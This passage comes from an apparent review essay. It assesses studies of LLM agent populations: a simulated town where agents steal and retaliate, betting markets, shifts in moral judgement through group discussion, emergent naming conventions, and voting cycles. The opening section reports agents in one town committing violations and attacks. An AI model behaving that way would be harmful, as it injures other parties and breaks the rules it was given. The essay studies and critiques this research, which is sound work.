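Akkil and colleagues conclude that an agent's alignment depends partly on the population around it. They suggest that the norms of calmer neighbours restrained the Grok agents in the mixed town, but incentives or beliefs could also explain the difference. If many attacks in the Grok town were retaliation, an agent with fewer attackers around it would have had less reason to fight, whatever its preferences. The mixed town also had only three Grok agents, each with a particular role, while the figure for the Grok town is an average over all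 ten roles.

Agents that ran on the same model in the same town also behaved very differently from each other. The three Gemini agents in the mixed town had violation rates of 7.8%, 3.1% and 0.6%, which differ by much more than Gemini's averages in the two towns do. Claude's increase from 0% to 0.04% comes from three violations by one agent.

Akkil and colleagues ran each configuration several times and say the general character of each town was consistent, but they report figures from only one run of each. The ten agents in a town aren't independent tests, because one early theft can start a feud that involves everyone. Two of the five towns died out. If every town had a 50% chance of dying out, whichever model ran it, exactly two would die out 31% of the time. The published runs therefore can't establish that the choice of model determined which towns survived, though detailed results from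 the other runs might.

The study also measured what agents did, not how they ranked outcomes. Researchers could check for a change in preferences by giving each agent the same set of choices in private on the first and last day.

### Betting markets and changing payouts

In *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents*, Qian (2026) studied groups of Claude Opus 4.8 agents in a smaller experiment with much more control over incentives. Qian pre-registered the study, publishing the predictions and the criteria for passing them before collecting the data.

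In the first part, agents bet on the result of three coin flips after seeing different clues. All the stakes go into a pool, and the agents who bet on the true result share it in proportion to their bets. If an agent puts a share b of its wealth on the true result, and the wealth-weighted average of this share across all agents is B, its wealth is multiplied by b/B, so its log wealth grows by log b − log B. The log B term cancels in the difference between two agents' growth, which therefore depends only on their own bets. If they bet according to accurate beliefs, the average difference equals the difference in how much they know.

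Qian measures information in nats. An agent that knows the result of a fair coin flip has ln 2, or 0.693, nats, while one whose sensor is wrong 10% of the time has 0.368. The difference is 0.325 nats per round, so over 40 rounds the better-informed agent's wealth would typically grow by a factor of e^13, or about 440,000, relative to the other's. When Qian ran such a market, the best-informed agent ended with at least 99.9% of the wealth in all five runs. The agents differed only in what they knew, but an observer who saw only their final wealth might think that the richest agent cared more about money.

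| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| Differences in growth match differences in information | Held; largest error 0.046 nats, with a limit of 0.05 |
| A new clue adds less value for a group that already has more clues | Held |
| Two clues that are useless separately can be valuable together | Held |
| No group's growth exceeds the total uncertainty about the result | Held |
| Final wealth follows the order of information | Held in 4 of 5 markets |
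| Agents with the same clue end up equally wealthy | Failed |
| Distance from a target changes smoothly with incentives | Could not be tested |
| Reducing a competing reward works better than raising a bonus | Inconclusive |

The first result mainly shows that Opus 4.8 reasoned accurately about its clues. The result is a mathematical identity when agents report accurate probabilities, and Qian calculated growth from those reported probabilities rather than from the live bets. The failed prediction shows how chance can lead identical agents to different outcomes. Some agents bet everything on one result, and those that lost had nothing left to recover with, even if a twin had the same information.

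In the second part, 20 agents repeatedly chose a position from 0 to 15. Position 0 was the target and gave a bonus of γ. A competing reward rose to a peak of 12g at position 12, and agents also received a small reward for choosing the same position as their neighbours. Qian predicted that the group's average distance from the target would be proportional to Vg/γ, where V is the variance of the agents' positions. Testing this required a variance of at least 5.31, but the highest in 72 runs was 4.85. The median was zero, which means that all the agents had gathered at one position in at least half the runs.

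Where they gathered depended mostly on which payout was larger. With g = 0.7, the competing reward peaked at 8.4. When γ was 18, every agent chose the target in all eight runs. When γ was 6, seven groups gathered near the peak and one near the target, a difference that Qian attributes to chance early in the run. Raising γ to 6.5 didn't bring the groups to the target. Lowering g to 0.2, which reduced the peak to 2.4, brought all eight groups there. (This last comparison was exploratory and didn't count towards the pre-registered verdict.)

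The groups went from almost completely misaligned to perfectly aligned, as measured by their distance from the target. A constant preference for higher payouts explains the change, because the prompt told the agents what each position paid. In the eight runs with γ = 6, the same model with the same payouts reached two different results, so inferring preferences from where a group ends up can be misleading.

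### Moral judgements after a discussion

Erisken, Gothard and colleagues (2025), in *MAEBE*, studied how discussion affects moral judgements. Six models, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, rated their agreement with 90 statements on a scale from 1 to 7. Some statements were about causing harm for a greater good, and others about making sacrifices for strangers. Each model answered alone and in groups of six, which discussed each statement for four rounds.

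Models that answered alone were also told they belonged to a group, so the discussion was the main difference between the conditions. The first answer in each discussion also closely matched the answers the same model gave alone. These controls make it reasonable to attribute later changes to the discussion.

The changes were mostly small, with an effect size below 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 in ten of 12 comparisons. In groups of copies of one model, final answers clearly differed from solo answers in six of these comparisons, and a seventh was borderline, although Erisken and colleagues describe the share as two thirds. The statistical tests also treated the six final answers from each group as independent. When a group has converged on one answer, the other five copies add little evidence beyond the first, so the tests overstate how certain the differences are.

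In groups that mixed all six models, the effect size for statements about harm was 0.42. It fell to zero when the researchers rewrote the statements to express the opposite view and reversed the scale. A real change in how the group weighed harm should have appeared under both wordings.

Erisken and colleagues also had a language model classify agents' reasons for their answers. It identified peer pressure in 62.8% of the relevant responses from Claude, but only 0.2% of those from Gemini. However, the prompt invited agents to change their answer if another agent had a stronger rationale, and the researchers had selected this prompt because it made most groups converge. The phrase "others make a good point" counted as a sign of peer pressure, though it could equally describe an agent that had learned it was mistaken. Letting agents give a final answer in private would help to distinguish real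 agreement from public conformity.

### Conventions without an initial favourite

Moral statements may have better and worse answers, whereas a convention can be completely arbitrary. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had groups of 24 copies of a model play a naming game. In each interaction, two agents each chose a letter from a list, gaining 100 points if the letters matched and losing 50 if they didn't. Each agent remembered only its last five interactions, and the prompt didn't mention a larger group.

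Each group chose among ten letters and settled on one, which took about 15 rounds or fewer for three of the four models. Some letters won much more often than others, partly because individual agents sometimes favoured certain letters from the start. But groups showed biases even when the agents' first choices were unbiased.

The researchers traced this with Llama 3.1 70B and a choice between Q and M. In 10,000 first choices, the model picked M 50.8% of the time, which isn't significantly different from half. By the third interaction, it picked M 56.3% of the time. An agent that plays M and then Q, and fails to match both times, next plays M 85% of the time. An agent that plays Q and then M, and fails to match both times, next plays Q only 45% of the time, when it would do so 85% of the time if the model treated the letters alike.

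So the agents had no detectable bias in their first choice, but their responses to experience were biased. Testing a single agent with an empty memory would miss this bias. Researchers could find it without a group by giving one agent several invented histories.

The convention could form without any change in the agents' preferences. The agents earned points only for matching, so an agent that expected its partner to play M had a reason to play M too. The prompt included an instruction to predict a player's next choice. Ashery and colleagues then added agents that always played the other letter. Depending on the model and the letter, these agents had to make up between 2% and 67% of the group to overturn an established convention. In one model, the weaker convention collapsed without any of them.

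### Whether a group can have a utility function

A group's choices can be incoherent even if every member has a stable utility function. Suppose three agents vote on how to spend a shared budget and rank the options as follows.

| Agent | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Library | Clinic | Park |
| 2 | Clinic | Park | Library |
| 3 | Park | Library | Clinic |

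Agents 1 and 3 prefer the library to the clinic, agents 1 and 2 prefer the clinic to the park, and agents 2 and 3 prefer the park to the library. The majority preferences form a cycle, so no utility function fits all three votes.

If the agents vote on two options and then vote between the winner and the third, the order of the votes decides the result. When they start with the library and the clinic, the library wins and then loses to the park. When they start with the clinic and the park, the clinic wins and then loses to the library. An observer who saw the group choose the park one week and the library the next might conclude that its members had changed their minds.

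Such cycles may be uncommon. If three agents ranked three options at random, 12 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings (about 6%) would produce a cycle. Copies of a model with identical rankings would never produce one. Three agents also can't produce a cycle if the options lie on a scale, such as spending 10, 20 or 30 credits, and each agent ranks amounts lower the further they are from its favourite in either direction.

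Requiring a larger majority is another way to avoid the cycle. In Emergence World, a proposal needs 70% of the votes, and two votes out of three is only 67%. With that threshold, our three agents would always keep the option they already had. The group's preferences would then be incomplete instead of intransitive.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more options, no rule based only on members' rankings can always meet all four of these conditions: it produces a consistent group ranking, respects unanimous preferences, ranks any two options using only how members rank those two, and doesn't give one member complete control.

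Adding up the members' utilities does produce a consistent ranking, because the sum depends on the sizes of the utilities as well as their order. Suppose each agent assigns 3, 2 and 1 to its first, second and third choices. Every option then totals 6. But the unit of each agent's utility is arbitrary, so we could also double agent 3's numbers, which would give the park 9, the library 8 and the clinic 7. If we doubled agent 1's instead, the library would come first. The group has a definite utility function only after someone decides how much weight to give each member, and the members' choices can't determine those weights.
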